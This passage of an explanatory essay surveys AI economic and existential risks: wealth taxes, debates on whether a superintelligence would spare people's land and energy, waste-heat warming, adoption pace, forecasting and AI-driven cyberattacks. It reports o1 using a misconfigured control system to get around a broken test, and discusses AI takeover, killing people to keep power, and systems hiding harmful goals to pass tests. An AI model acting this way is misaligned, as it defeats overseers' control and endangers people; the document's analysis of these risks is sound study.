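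*Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (2026) also finds that taxing wealth reduces wealth inequality far more than taxing income. In its simulations, wealth taxes cut the Gini coefficient for wealth from about 0.63 to 0.15, even though some owners avoided the tax or moved their capital abroad. An income tax that paid for a basic income left wealth almost as concentrated as before. A basic income can still feed people without changing who owns what, but governments in the simulations that promised one without taxing enough ran into debts that grew out of control.

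Heads of AI companies have endorsed parts of these plans. Sam Altman of OpenAI has called for taxing capital instead of labour and giving citizens ownership directly, and Dario Amodei of Anthropic has suggested that a large basic income might be a small part of the answer, as *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) records. Governments could also buy stakes. Nayebi points to Singapore and Abu Dhabi, whose public funds give them investment returns on top of tax revenue.

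Ownership gives people a stronger claim than a yearly budget decision, but the claim still depends on a state that enforces it, and a legislature that creates shares nobody may sell can also cancel them. *Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* therefore urges governments to pass AI taxes before they lose the incentive to do so. People could likewise demand shares most effectively while employers and governments still need their work.

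## Would far more capable AI systems leave people enough land, energy and a livable climate?

AI systems far more capable than people might be able to ignore property rights, because no court or army could stop them. They could then use land, sunlight and raw materials without paying. People would keep enough to live on only if the AI systems gained more by trading with them than by taking what they had, or if the systems cared what happened to them. Even systems that took nothing from anyone could use so much energy that the planet became too hot to live on.

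### When trading pays better than taking

A strong party can gain from trading with a weak one and still gain more by taking what the weak one has. Trade pays better if

*T* > *R* − *C*

where *T* is the stronger side's yearly gain from trade, *R* is what it could earn each year by using the other side's land and resources itself, and *C* is the yearly cost of seizing and holding them.

Suppose a mining company makes $2 million a year by trading with a village, and could make $5 million a year by digging up the village's land. If seizing the land would cost $4 million a year in guards, fines and lost business, the company would net only $1 million, so it trades. If that cost falls to $1 million, seizing the land would net $4 million, more than trade brings in, and the village is in danger. As the stronger side gains power, all three amounts can shift against the weaker side. The company might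 spend less to overcome resistance, replace what the villagers sell with machines, and find more profitable uses for the land.

Comparative advantage explains how both sides can gain from trade, but not whether the stronger side could gain more by force. *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth* gives the example of Native Americans, whose labour was not necessarily worth more to Europeans than their land.

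Pessimists often argue that far more capable AI wouldn't trade with people, just as people don't trade with ants. Grace (2023), in *We don't trade with ants*, concluded that the ants' weakness doesn't explain why people don't. A million ants eat about 2 kilograms of food a day, which costs around $3. If they would work for $5, they could probably keep the floor of a small cafeteria free of crumbs, while a human cleaner costs about $35 an hour. They could also clear pipes or look for leaks inside walls. People couldn't get this work by force, because killing the ants yields only some dirt and a few crumbs.

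Grace thinks people don't trade with ants because they can't tell the ants what they want done or what they would give in return. AI systems can talk to people, so they would not face this obstacle. Even someone with no useful skills can offer to move out of the way, which saves the stronger side the trouble of removing them.

But being able to communicate does not guarantee trade. People understand dogs well enough to train them, but they own dogs rather than trade with them. Slaveholders could talk to the people they enslaved, but took their labour by force. Ants are also unusual in that they can do things people have no machines for. Grace concedes that people may at some point be less useful to AI systems than ants could be to us.

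In *But why would the AI kill us?*, written partly in answer to Grace, Nate Soares argues that a capable enough AI would stop trading with people once it could turn the matter in their bodies into a better trading partner, or into a machine that needs no payment. In the formula, *R* then includes everything the AI could build from what people use. Trade could still protect people for a while because, as Grace points out, AI systems might become very powerful well before they can replace people in every niche, and until then people would have something to sell.

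### The sunlight argument

Some people expect superintelligence to leave Earth alone because the rest of the solar system has far more resources. Earth's share of the available energy does look negligible.

| Flow of energy | Terawatts (trillions of watts) |
|---|---|
| The Sun's whole output | 380 trillion |
| Sunlight that reaches Earth | 174,000 |
| Sunlight that Earth absorbs | 120,000 |
| Humanity's energy use | 20 |
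| Food energy for 8 billion people | 0.8 |

An AI seeking as much energy as possible could surround the Sun with solar collectors (a Dyson sphere). Earth intercepts about 4.5 parts in 10 billion of the Sun's light, so leaving a gap for Earth would reduce the energy the AI collects by that share. Yudkowsky compares this with asking Bernard Arnault, a businessman then worth about $170 billion, for $77. Arnault could easily afford it, but whether he gives it depends on what he wants, and he does not send $77 to everyone who would like it.

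Keeping people alive could take even fewer resources. A human body runs on about 100 watts, so 8 billion people need 800 gigawatts, or less than five millionths of the sunlight that reaches Earth. Growing their food would take at least a hundred times more, since crops store less than about 1% of the light that falls on them, but that is still a tiny share. Needing so little would not protect people from an AI that did not care about them at all, because it would value even a tiny amount of extra energy more than their survival.

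Readers of Yudkowsky's essay objected that Arnault does give money away. One put his donations at about $100 million, which as a share of his fortune would be more than a million times larger than the share of the Sun's energy that Earth needs. Yudkowsky answers that rich people give to causes they choose, and that a superintelligence might be just as generous towards things that have nothing to do with people.

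Yudkowsky argues that companies would not settle for an AI that wanted little energy. If a company's AI settled down in the woods with a small solar panel, the company would call it a failure and build another. Training AI to solve harder problems also tends to make it more persistent. In a 2024 security test, OpenAI's model o1 had to break into a program and retrieve a hidden text, but the program had failed to start. The model searched the network, found a badly configured control system, and used it to start a new copy of the program that printed the text.

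That episode is evidence of persistence at an assigned task, which is very different from seeking unlimited energy. But the argument does not require every AI to seek unlimited energy. If most systems sought little and one sought all of it, that one could take what the others left, unless they stopped it.

In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares predict that a superintelligence built with anything like present methods would kill everyone on Earth. *Its Favorite Things*, a page on the book's website, lists two central points: people are not the most efficient solution to almost any problem, and AI is unlikely to care about them even slightly. The first means that an AI with other goals would have better uses for the land and energy people need. The second is more controversial, because if AI did care slightly, there would be reason to hope it would spare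 people, which would take few of its resources.

### Would slight concern be enough?

Paul Christiano, who helped develop the technique of training chatbots on human ratings, made the strongest reply in a comment on *But why would the AI kill us?* He guessed that an AI would gain only a billionth to a trillionth more resources by killing everyone. Keeping Earth livable would slow its expansion, probably by about a month. If the AI expects to use the resources of many galaxies for ten billion years, a month is less than one part in 100 billion of that time.

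Humanity would spend a trillionth of its resources, about $100 a year, on almost anything a few people care about, and it already spends far more on protecting wildlife. Christiano argued that an AI would therefore need to care about people only very slightly to let them live. Carl Shulman, another longtime AI risk researcher, agreed with his comment "approximately in full".

*What are the best arguments for/against AIs being "slightly 'nice'"?* collects Christiano's reasons for expecting AI systems to care at least slightly about what people want. Humans are the only highly intelligent species anyone has observed, and they devote more than a millionth of their resources to what weaker creatures want, even though nobody designed them to be kind. AI systems learn from human writing, and companies train them to behave kindly, so it would be strange to be nearly certain that they will end up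 with less than a millionth as much kindness as people have. Christiano accepts one reason for doubt. Human kindness evolved before people were clever enough to see when it was a disadvantage, whereas developers keep training AI systems as the systems become more capable. If kindness were often a disadvantage in training, it might disappear.

Even the optimists in this debate expect an AI takeover to be a catastrophe, though their estimates are guesses about something nobody has observed. Christiano put the chance that it would kill billions of people at about 50%. In Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, Ryan Greenblatt guesses that if AI systems seized nearly all power against their developers' intentions, about half of all people would die on average, and the chance of extinction would be about 25%. He sees an 85% chance that the AI systems would have some slight motive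 to keep people alive, but a 20% chance that this would not be enough.

Greenblatt describes several ways in which a slight motive could fail:

- **Impatience.** An AI that cared mainly about the near future would find a month's delay expensive.
- **Competition.** AI systems racing one another might each lose too much by slowing down.
- **Neglect.** People and organizations often fail to act on very small priorities, and an AI might never get round to this one.

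Competition may be the most serious of these. In a war between AI systems, one that moved a few days faster could end up with a much larger share of everything, so sparing people might reduce its share by far more than a billionth. Christiano thought this was the most likely reason for humanity to die out after a takeover.

An AI could also kill people to gain power or keep it. Soares pointed out that people who had built one superintelligence could build another, and that killing them might be easier than watching them forever. Shulman replied that a superintelligence in full control could assign several AI guards to every person using a trivial share of its resources. That makes sense for an AI that has already won, but a weaker one still struggling for control might see mass killing as its best chance of winning.

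### The difference between caring a little and caring enough

Soares doubts that an AI's slight concern for people would lead it to help them. In his exchange with Christiano, he imagines being able to give all fish what they want for $5. He might do it, but not if the same $5 could help the fish grow into creatures that understood friendship, an outcome he values more. An AI might likewise use the few resources it set aside for humanity on something it liked better than the people who already exist.

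In *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, another page on the book's website, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that only a few of the many ways of caring about people would lead to a future people wanted. People who love nature might still want to rid it of parasites that eat animals alive, and an AI that wanted to preserve humanity might similarly want to edit people. An AI that granted every wish within a small budget might destroy humanity the first time somebody wished for it. Yudkowsky and Soares do not predict any of these outcomes.

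Christiano answered that ordinary kindness includes paying attention to what the other side wants. Someone who tried to help a weaker species, and found that it regarded the help as murder, would try something else. Soares thought this kind of concern was much rarer than Christiano did, but he partly conceded the point and became more inclined to think that an AI might reshape people to suit itself instead of killing them. People facing that prospect might not count it as survival.

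Whether an AI that cares slightly about people would save them also depends on whether the amount it would give them grows with its resources. Suppose that keeping Earth livable takes 100 units of resources, and that an AI expects to control a trillion. If it sets aside a billionth of what it has for people, they get 1,000 units, which is plenty. Another AI might value their survival as much as 10 units of whatever else it wants. It would give up 5 units to save them but not 100, so it would let them die however many resources it gained.

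Both of these systems care a little, but only the first cares enough. A reader of *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* compared the second to a shopper who gets $5 worth of pleasure from a peach and 5 cents' worth from an apple. The shopper buys only peaches, rather than spending 1% of the fruit budget on apples. Greenblatt replied that people often show the first kind of concern. Hardly anyone would kill the inhabitants of a planet to gain one more galaxy, even a very useful one.

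Later in the same discussion, Greenblatt estimated only about a 35% chance that AI systems would themselves care enough about people to spend one ten-billionth of their resources on them. He placed more hope in trade, because aliens, or other civilizations that the AI could only guess at, might reward it for having kept people alive. But nobody knows whether such trading partners exist, and they might be satisfied with stored copies of human minds. Keeping people alive in a shelter would also take fewer resources than preserving the whole planet, so even an AI that cared enough to prevent extinction might let the oceans boil.

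Sparing people would take far more capable AI systems few resources, which is a good reason to doubt that extinction is certain. It gives little reason to expect that people would keep the land and climate they have now, because preserving those would take more resources than keeping people alive and would require the systems to care about people in a more specific way.

### How industry could overheat the planet

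In the same comment, Christiano called climate damage from rapid industrial growth a much more plausible danger than a Dyson sphere. Greenhouse gases are one cause of such damage, but clean energy would not remove the problem, because nearly all the energy people use ends up as heat. The electricity a data centre uses heats the air or water that cools its machines, and a car's brakes turn its motion into heat.

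Humanity uses 20 terawatts of power, which adds about 0.04 watts of heat per square metre of the Earth's surface (Balbi and Lingam, 2024, *Waste Heat and Habitability*). The greenhouse gases people have added trap about 2.7 watts per square metre, so waste heat has little effect on the climate today. After about six doublings of energy use, waste heat would equal the heat those gases trap now. Another six or seven doublings would bring it to the 120,000 terawatts that Earth absorbs from the Sun.

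Earth keeps a steady temperature when it sends as much heat into space as it takes in. The heat that an object radiates rises with the fourth power of its temperature in kelvins, which count up from absolute zero at −273°C. Seen from space, Earth radiates like an object at about 255 kelvins, or −18°C. (The ground is warmer because greenhouse gases trap some of its heat.) If industry produced as much heat as Earth absorbs from the Sun, the planet would have to radiate twice as much:

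new radiating temperature = 255 × 2^(1/4) ≈ 303 kelvins

This is a rise of nearly 50°C. For smaller amounts of heat, Balbi and Lingam derive a formula that amounts to

warming = *T*₀ · [(1 + *Q*/*E*)^(1/4) − 1]

where *T*₀ is the starting temperature, *Q* is the waste heat and *E* is the sunlight that Earth absorbs. The average temperature at the ground is about 288 kelvins, or 15°C, and the table uses this as *T*₀.

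| Doublings of energy use | Terawatts | Warming at the ground | If use doubles every year | If use grows 2% a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 640 | 0.4°C | 5 years | 175 years |
| 8 | 5,120 | 3°C | 8 years | 280 years |
| 10 | 20,480 | 12°C | 10 years | 350 years |
| 12.6 | 120,000 | 54°C | 13 years | 440 years |

After ten doublings, heat in the places where most people now live would exceed the wet-bulb limit of 35°C, if Sherwood and Huber's simulations are right. Chips can run at temperatures that would kill a person, so the AI systems could keep working. The formula is only a rough guide. It treats the planet as one uniform surface and holds the greenhouse effect and the Earth's reflectivity fixed. It also ignores the time the oceans take to warm up, which would delay part of the heating if energy use grew very fast. But a warmer atmosphere would hold more water vapour, which would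 trap more heat.

If energy use grows 2% a year, waste heat will not become a serious problem for centuries. Balbi and Lingam find that even 1% growth would end habitable conditions on a planet like Earth within about 1,000 years, but a society with that much time could foresee this and respond. If energy use doubled every year, warming from waste heat would rise from 3°C to 12°C in two years.

### Could energy use double every year?

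Most economists expect AI to add a few percentage points to growth at best. *The AI Industrial Explosion*, a series by the physicist Damon Binder, estimates how fast an economy could grow if machines did all the work. The limit would then be how quickly mines, factories and power plants could produce more mines, factories and power plants. Binder calculates that speed from government tables that record what each industry buys from every other.

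He finds that the economy could double in about a year with current production methods. The estimate falls to between four and eight months in a later part of the series, which allows for improvements such as cheaper, shorter-lived equipment. According to the part on cheap power, energy production is the tightest bottleneck with current technology, so much of the effort in an economy growing that fast would go into power plants.

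These estimates are maximums, and an economy could grow more slowly for many reasons. Its energy use might also grow more slowly than its output, as has happened in many rich countries. But Forethought's *How fast is post-AGI growth?* reports that Binder doubts such restraint would last under competition. A country or company that held back would soon be much smaller than one that did not.

Fossil fuels could not supply 12 doublings, so growth on that scale would need something like nuclear fusion. Solar panels on the ground would heat the planet less than fusion, because most of the light they collect would have warmed the Earth anyway. The extra heat comes from light that the ground or clouds would have reflected. By Balbi and Lingam's formula, this extra heat would equal about 30% of the power collected if the panels were perfectly black and efficient. Real panels would add more heat for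 each unit of electricity, since they convert only about a fifth of the light.

However, solar power takes land. Sunlight at the ground averages very roughly 185 watts per square metre over day and night. Panels that convert a fifth of it into electricity would have to cover nearly all the world's land to supply the 5,120 terawatts in the table's second row, leaving almost no room for farms. Putting panels at sea would help, but one or two more doublings in power use would fill that space too. Industry on Earth could therefore take away people's climate or their farmland, depending on how it got its power.

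### Moving industry off Earth

Efficiency gains would delay warming from waste heat only briefly if energy use grew fast. If engineers cut the heat from every activity by 90%, energy use could double about 3.3 more times before the planet reached the same temperature. That would take about 116 years at 2% growth, but little more than three years if energy use doubled every year. Moving 90% of industry into space would give the same delay if the tenth left on Earth kept doubling. Power plants in space would not help if they beamed their energy down to factories on Earth, because the factories would still turn it into heat.

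Capping energy use on Earth and putting all further growth in space would work. A cap of 640 terawatts would allow 32 times as much energy as people use today and would warm the ground by only about 0.4°C. Industry in space could keep growing, since the Sun gives off about 2.2 billion times as much light as Earth receives. Chips do not need air or soil, so much of the computing could move to space.

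The cap would slow growth mainly in the early years, when there were few factories in space and building on Earth was the fastest way to expand. A company that built another power plant on Earth would get all the benefit, while everyone shared the heat. A company that obeyed the cap could fall behind one that did not, just as an AI at war could lose by slowing down to spare people.

Reflecting more sunlight back into space could offset some of the heat. Offsetting 5,120 terawatts would require blocking about 4% of the sunlight that Earth now absorbs. Offsetting 120,000 terawatts would require blocking all of it, which would kill crops.

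### What the conclusion depends on

The prediction that AI would use up what people need assumes that the AI's goals leave out human survival, that nobody can restrain it, and that its industry keeps growing on Earth. Yudkowsky and Soares consider the first two assumptions very likely if anyone builds superintelligence with present methods. A Lawfare review of their book argues that they leave open how hard it is to give AI the right goals, whether an AI with the wrong ones could overthrow humanity, and what will happen before the first superhuman system exists.

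If AI systems cared enough about people, they would leave them enough land and energy, because they would give up little by doing so. If they did not care but people or other AI systems could restrain them, they would still stand to lose a lot by taking those resources. Several AI systems of similar strength might uphold property rights because any of them could be the next victim. It is less clear whether those rights would extend to people. In the 19th century, European powers negotiated borders with one another in Africa while taking the land from the people who lived there.

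Moving industry into space would remove the waste heat, but it would not protect people from an uncaring AI that later surrounded the Sun. The sunlight argument therefore depends on only the first two premises. The danger is also more distant, because an AI would have to build an enormous industry before it could block the Sun.

Even AI systems with no goals of their own could create dangerous amounts of waste heat. Obedient machines working for human owners would produce just as much heat if no government limited them. Governments have agreed to limit a shared pollutant before. In 1974 chemists warned that gases used in refrigerators and spray cans could destroy the ozone layer, and in 1987 countries signed a treaty to cut their production. That took 13 years. If waste heat doubled every year, it would take about as long to rise from its present level to the amount of heat Earth absorbs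 from the Sun.

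## Can people and institutions adapt as fast as AI changes?

AI improved faster in 2025 and 2026 than almost anyone had forecast, yet most of the economy changed little. Optimists think this lag between AI's abilities and their use will give institutions time to adjust. Pessimists doubt this will be enough time, because people adjust by making mistakes and correcting them, and a capable enough AI opponent might not let them try again.

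### Why AI may change society slowly

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make the fullest case for optimism in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They use "normal" to compare AI to electricity and the internet, which changed nearly everything, but over decades and with people in charge.

"AI as Normal Technology" divides the progress of a new technology into four steps. Researchers invent a method, companies build products with it, people start using the products, and finally workplaces, laws and habits change to make good use of them. Benefits and harms arise mostly in the later steps, and each step has its own speed limit. For nearly 40 years after Edison's first central power station opened, for example, electricity barely raised measured productivity. Factory owners saw large gains only after they had redesigned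 their buildings around production lines and changed how they hired and trained people.

Narayanan and Kapoor see the same lag in AI. By August 2024, 40% of US adults had used AI that generates text or images, but using it took up only 0.5 to 3.5% of working hours. In a later guide in their AI as Normal Technology newsletter, they add that nearly a year after ChatGPT gained models that reason at length before answering, fewer than 1% of its users turned to them on any given day.

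The lag is longest where mistakes have serious consequences. The company Epic sold hospitals a tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It did well in the company's own tests but missed two-thirds of the cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so it was partly predicting what doctors already knew. Self-driving cars took more than two decades to develop because each round of road tests had to be safe enough to allow the next. Learning more about medicine or economic policy also requires experiments on people, and societies limit how fast anyone may run them.

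The guide predicts that AI's effects will be slow even if AI learns to improve itself, because the bottlenecks lie outside the AI systems. Narayanan and Kapoor concede that they are more likely to be wrong if that happens, and that if they are wrong, it will probably be about the whole picture rather than a detail.

### How people would stay in control

Better tools and knowledge give people today far more power over their surroundings than their distant ancestors had, even though their bodies and brains are nearly the same. Narayanan and Kapoor treat AI as one more such tool. They expect people working with AI to match AI alone at most tasks that matter, and they consider "superintelligence", as it is usually described, incoherent.

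They accept that AI's capabilities may grow without limit, but deny that people would have to give capable systems much power. Companies can audit AI systems before using them, monitor them during use, restrict what they can access, and install circuit breakers that stop them when something goes wrong. Having a person approve every decision would not work, in their view, because the person would end up approving everything or the company would lose to a less careful rival. Instead, many jobs would consist of specifying and supervising what AI does, much as factory workers now supervise machines that do what their predecessors did by hand.

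Narayanan and Kapoor expect market pressure to support this, since unreliable AI is bad for business. Among companies developing self-driving cars, Uber was notoriously lax about safety and had to sell its unit. Cruise lost its licence, while the more cautious Waymo pulled ahead. But harm caused by the software that selects what people see on social media is much harder to trace than a car crash, and Narayanan and Kapoor admit that neither markets nor regulators did much about it. They also leave military AI out of their analysis, which is a large omission because armies have strong reasons to hand decisions to faster machines.

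Narayanan and Kapoor recommend policies that make society more resilient to shocks nobody can foresee. Many of their proposals would help whether or not AI turns out to be a normal technology, such as protecting the free press, hiring technical experts into government, requiring companies to report accidents and getting defenders to adopt AI. Other measures, such as releasing powerful models for anyone to use, would spread power more widely but could make a superintelligence harder to control. They recommend pursuing those measures cautiously and being ready to change course.

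### How well forecasters judged the pace

In *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026), the writer Benjamin Todd compared 18 months of forecasts with what had happened. Todd found that the general public and superforecasters, people with an excellent record of predicting world events, had underestimated AI the most. AI experts did better but still underestimated it, while company leaders were slightly too optimistic.

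| What forecasters predicted | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems | 32% by the end of 2026 (Todd, who expected more than most) | 94% by September 2026 |
| Length of task that AI completes 80% of the time, measured by how long it takes a person | 3 hours by the end of 2026 (most forecasters) | 3 hours by April 2026 |
| Combined yearly revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion by the end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
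| Share of work tasks done with AI's help | 4% by the end of 2025 (most forecasters) | 5.7% |
| AI solves a famous open mathematics problem | About 2054 (AI researchers surveyed in December 2024) | September 2026 |
| Large effects on output and employment | Not by late 2026 (most forecasters) | None so far |

Todd argued in March 2025 that AGI might well arrive by 2030, so these results suit his view, but he also counts his own errors. Other forecasters did better. According to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?*, the median forecast for FrontierMath at the end of 2025 was 40%, and the actual score was 40.7%. The same forecasters were 20 percentage points too low on a test of hacking skill, an area where a surprise can do harm quickly.

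Narayanan and Kapoor told people to expect fast progress with little visible effect on the economy. Even $100 billion a year is less than 0.1% of world output. But forecasters also underestimated how quickly people would use AI and pay for it, so the lag between progress and economic effect may be getting shorter. Narayanan and Kapoor call the rate of adoption a key measure to watch. One of their examples is out of date. In 2025 they wrote that AI's effect on real software engineering appeared modest, but AI now writes most of the code at the leading AI companies.

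AI may already be affecting some workers. Brookings' *Research on AI and the labor market* describes a 2025 study by Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen that used payroll records to track employment by age and occupation. Employment fell more for young workers in occupations where AI could do more of the work, but not in other occupations. A shift of this size can hurt new workers yet be too small to show up in national figures.

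Narayanan and Kapoor also made two testable predictions. They said AI would not do meaningfully better than trained people at forecasting political events, or at persuading people to act against their own interests. The Forecasting Research Institute, which compares AI forecasts with human ones, found in 2026 that AI had overtaken the typical member of the public but still trailed superforecasters by about 20%. It projected that AI would match superforecasters by mid-2027. To refute the prediction about forecasting, AI would have to keep improving until it did meaningfully better than they do.

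The evidence on persuasion is less informative. In 2025 Francesco Salvi and colleagues found that GPT-4, given a few personal details about its opponent, was more often than not the more persuasive of the two in short online debates. But people lose nothing by changing an opinion, and Narayanan and Kapoor had already objected that such experiments cannot show whether AI could talk someone into doing something dangerous or giving up something they value.

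### Which workers could change jobs

Even a slow change can ruin people who have little to fall back on. In *How Adaptable Are American Workers to AI-Induced Job Displacement?*, Manning and Aguirre (2026) ranked 356 occupations, covering about 96% of US workers, by how well their workers could cope with losing their jobs. Their index gives equal weight to workers' savings, how well their skills suit other jobs, how dense the labour market is where they live, and the share of them under 55. They compared this ranking with an earlier estimate of how much of each occupation's work language models could help with.

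*Measuring US workers' capacity to adapt to AI-driven job displacement* (Manning, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026) found that the workers most exposed to AI are better placed than average to adapt to losing their jobs. Of the 37.1 million people in the most exposed quarter of the workforce, 26.5 million have occupations that rank above the median for capacity to adapt. Many are managers, analysts or software developers. But 6.1 million people, or 4.2% of the workforce, are in both the most exposed quarter and the quarter least able to adapt. Most of them do clerical and administrative work, and 86% are women.

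The way the index measures skills limits what it can tell us about a much larger change. An occupation's score for transferable skills is

*T* = Σ *E* · *s* · (1 + *g*) / Σ *E* · (1 + *g*)

where the sums run over the occupations a worker might move to, *E* is the number of jobs in each, *s* is how similar its skills are to the worker's own, and *g* is its expected growth. Suppose every occupation is about to lose 90% of its jobs. Then 1 + *g* is 0.1 everywhere, the top and bottom of the fraction shrink equally, and *T* stays the same. A worker would look just as adaptable as before, with a tenth as many jobs to apply for.

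The final index ranks workers by how well they would probably do after losing a job, so half of them would be above the median even if none could find work. Web developers and software testers score 97 out of 100, although many of the jobs most like theirs are also in software, where AI is strongest.

Manning and colleagues acknowledge that their index is most informative when one person loses a job while related occupations stay stable, and most of their evidence comes from local layoffs. If AI affected many related occupations at once, the number of jobs left might matter more than the workers' own characteristics. The study is therefore good evidence that most exposed workers could cope with the sort of layoffs that have happened before, but weak evidence about whether they could cope with AGI.

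### Attack and defence in computer security

People who attack computer systems took up AI agents quickly. In November 2026, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks that use AI (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*). The agents worked faster than human attackers, searched exhaustively and cost little to run. Attackers reportedly used one of these agents against the European Commission in October.

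Even so, the agents exploited only familiar weaknesses and were easy to detect. The NCSC said that good security practice would prevent nearly everything it had seen. This supports Narayanan and Kapoor, who expected the defences that work against human attackers to work against AI. It also means the victims had reached a soft limit, since a remedy existed but they had not applied it. NCSC's *Cyber chief* (2026) blames "tech on the cheap" for leaving British organizations exposed, and warns that AI-powered attacks on critical infrastructure will come within two years.

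NCSC sounded more alarmed a week later in *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026), where it told every organization to reconsider its risks. It wants IT teams to connect fewer systems to the internet and to install security fixes within hours. Two AI models had solved the hardest hacking exercise built by the UK's AI Security Institute, in which nobody had planted a flaw for them to find, according to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026). The real attacks NCSC had seen up to November are therefore an uncertain guide to what attackers will be able to do next.

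Defenders have used AI well too. HAWK was a candidate for a US standard for digital signatures, the codes that prove a message or a piece of software is genuine. Experts had examined it for two years. In July 2026 an Anthropic model working with one researcher found an attack that effectively halved the strength of its keys. This took 60 hours and about $100,000 of computing, according to Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026). Halving the strength of a 128-bit key cuts the work of breaking it from about 2^128 steps to 2^64, roughly 18 billion billion times fewer.

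HAWK's designers withdrew it the day after Anthropic published the attack. Nobody had deployed it, so nobody had to replace any equipment. If banks and governments had already relied on it, they would have needed years to switch, and a criminal who found the same attack could have forged signatures in the meantime.

Fixing systems already in use is harder, and rushed fixes can cause failures. Within one week in November 2026, outages hit Microsoft 365, JPMorgan Chase, Apple and the US National Security Agency. The Associated Press reported in *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* that the companies and the government found no sign that the outages were connected or caused by an attack. But organizations were rushing to patch flaws that AI had found, and the US director of national intelligence blamed this patching for the outage at the National Security Agency.

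### Why an opponent is harder to adapt to than a flood

After a flood, engineers can see where the levee gave way and build it higher. The next flood may be bigger, but it won't seek out weak points, so what the engineers learned stays useful. An opponent that adapts can look for whatever they overlooked. If one of a building's 100 doors is unlocked, someone who tries a single door at random has a 1% chance of getting in, but a burglar who can try every door will always get in. AI agents make it easy for attackers to search this thoroughly.

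Opponents also improve. Bacteria evolve resistance to antibiotics without intending to, and doctors have kept ahead of most infections only because researchers found new drugs. In the race between decline and adjustment, the rate of decline was fixed, but an opponent that learns can raise that rate in response to what people do.

Computer security shows what this does to the time available. The average number of known but unfixed flaws in a company's systems is

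open flaws = flaws found per day × days needed to fix each one

If attackers find a new flaw every ten days and a company takes 30 days to fix each one, three flaws are open at any time. If AI lets the attackers find one every day, 30 are open. To get back to three, the company has to fix each flaw in three days, and rushing could cause an outage.

A company can usually recover from a break-in, so it can keep learning. People can learn by trial and error only if someone is still able to try again after each error, and if the opponent does not improve faster than they do. The table uses made-up numbers to show how much both conditions matter. It gives the chance that a society can still recover after several serious failures, any one of which might have been permanent.

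| Chance that a serious failure is permanent | Still able to recover after 5 failures | After 10 failures |
|---|---|---|
| 1% every time | 95% | 90% |
| 10% every time | 59% | 35% |
| 10% at first, halved after each failure as people learn | 82% | 81% |
| 1% at first, half as high again after each failure as the opponent learns faster | 87% | 27% |

In the third row, society starts with a high risk but learns enough from each failure to make later ones much safer. In the last row, the first failures are nearly harmless, and after five failures people are better off than in the third row. People in the last row might reasonably conclude that they are coping well.

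### When the first serious failure could be the last

Yudkowsky and Soares argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that people will not get to learn from superintelligence by trial and error. Developers can safely test an AI system only while it is too weak to overpower them. If they build one that is strong enough, it will be in a situation that no earlier test could reproduce, and if it has the wrong goals, nobody will be left to correct them. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this to launching a space probe, which engineers can test on the ground but can't bring back for repairs.

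Narayanan and Kapoor answer that no one would give such a system power. They imagine a robot told to fetch paperclips from a shop as quickly as possible. If it took the order literally, it might ignore traffic laws or steal, and its makers would shut it down and redesign it. A system has to perform well in minor roles before anyone trusts it with important ones, so one that lacked common sense would fail long before it could do serious harm.

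Testing works against careless systems, but not against a system that behaves well because it knows people are testing it. Suppose developers test 100 systems, of which 80 are safe, 15 are careless and five have harmful goals that they hide. The tests catch 14 of the careless ones. Of the 86 that pass, five still have hidden goals, so their share has risen from 5% to 5.8%. The systems that pass are much less likely to cause accidents as a group, but the tests have not reduced the danger that worries Yudkowsky and Soares. These numbers are invented, and nobody knows how many real systems, if any, would hide harmful goals.

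Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that researchers have already observed some deception in leading models, but they regard it as an engineering problem that developers can handle with better tests and continued monitoring. They call catastrophic misalignment a speculative risk, meaning it may turn out to be zero once researchers know more. They compare it to an asteroid that astronomers in early 2025 gave a 2% chance of hitting Earth, before further measurements ruled out an impact.

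Researchers could find out whether a particular system hides its goals. They are less likely to determine how large the overall risk is, because it also depends on what many companies and governments decide to build and how careful they are. In that respect the risk is more like that of nuclear war, which Narayanan and Kapoor give as an example of a risk that more measurement would not resolve.

The two sides also disagree about whether people will avoid giving AI systems power. Narayanan and Kapoor say companies that insist on human approval for every decision will lose to less safe competitors. Competition could weaken monitoring and access limits in the same way, especially as AI gets faster than the people supervising it. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that regulation has stopped this kind of competition before, for example in meatpacking and aviation. However, regulators in those industries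 could learn from accidents because the accidents killed only some people, and others survived to write the rules.

### Whether AI can protect people from AI

AI can strengthen defenders as well as attackers, and defenders have some lasting advantages. They can search their own systems for flaws before anyone else gets access. They can also examine the inside of an AI system they suspect, and put several layers of protection between it and anything dangerous. Narayanan and Kapoor warn that restricting powerful AI could leave defenders without it while determined attackers build their own. In some areas, defenders could win permanently. A program contains a limited number of flaws, and if AI helped its makers find and fix them without adding new ones, attackers would eventually have nothing to exploit.

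Martin reports that David Chismon, a senior technologist at the NCSC, expects AI to help attackers more than defenders for now, because organizations cannot yet rely on autonomous defences. An attacker can use a new tool the day it appears and loses little if it fails, but a hospital has to check that a fix won't shut down its equipment.

Defensive AI also has to do what the defenders intend. This is a reasonable assumption when the attackers are human criminals. But if the attackers are AI systems with hidden goals, people would be relying on other AI systems to report them, and developers may have trained both with the same methods and mistakes. Narayanan and Kapoor suggest using simpler, more reliable systems to supervise more capable ones. That could work well while the gap in capability is small, but nobody has shown how wide it can become before the supervisor misses serious problems.

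### Whether weaker systems would give enough warning

AI systems will probably cause smaller disasters before any could cause one that people can't recover from. Those early failures would show people what to guard against, much as earlier exposure to salt affected how often yeast populations recovered from a lethal dose. Some warnings have come without a disaster. The UK hacking exercise showed what new models could do, and the NCSC published its advice straight away.

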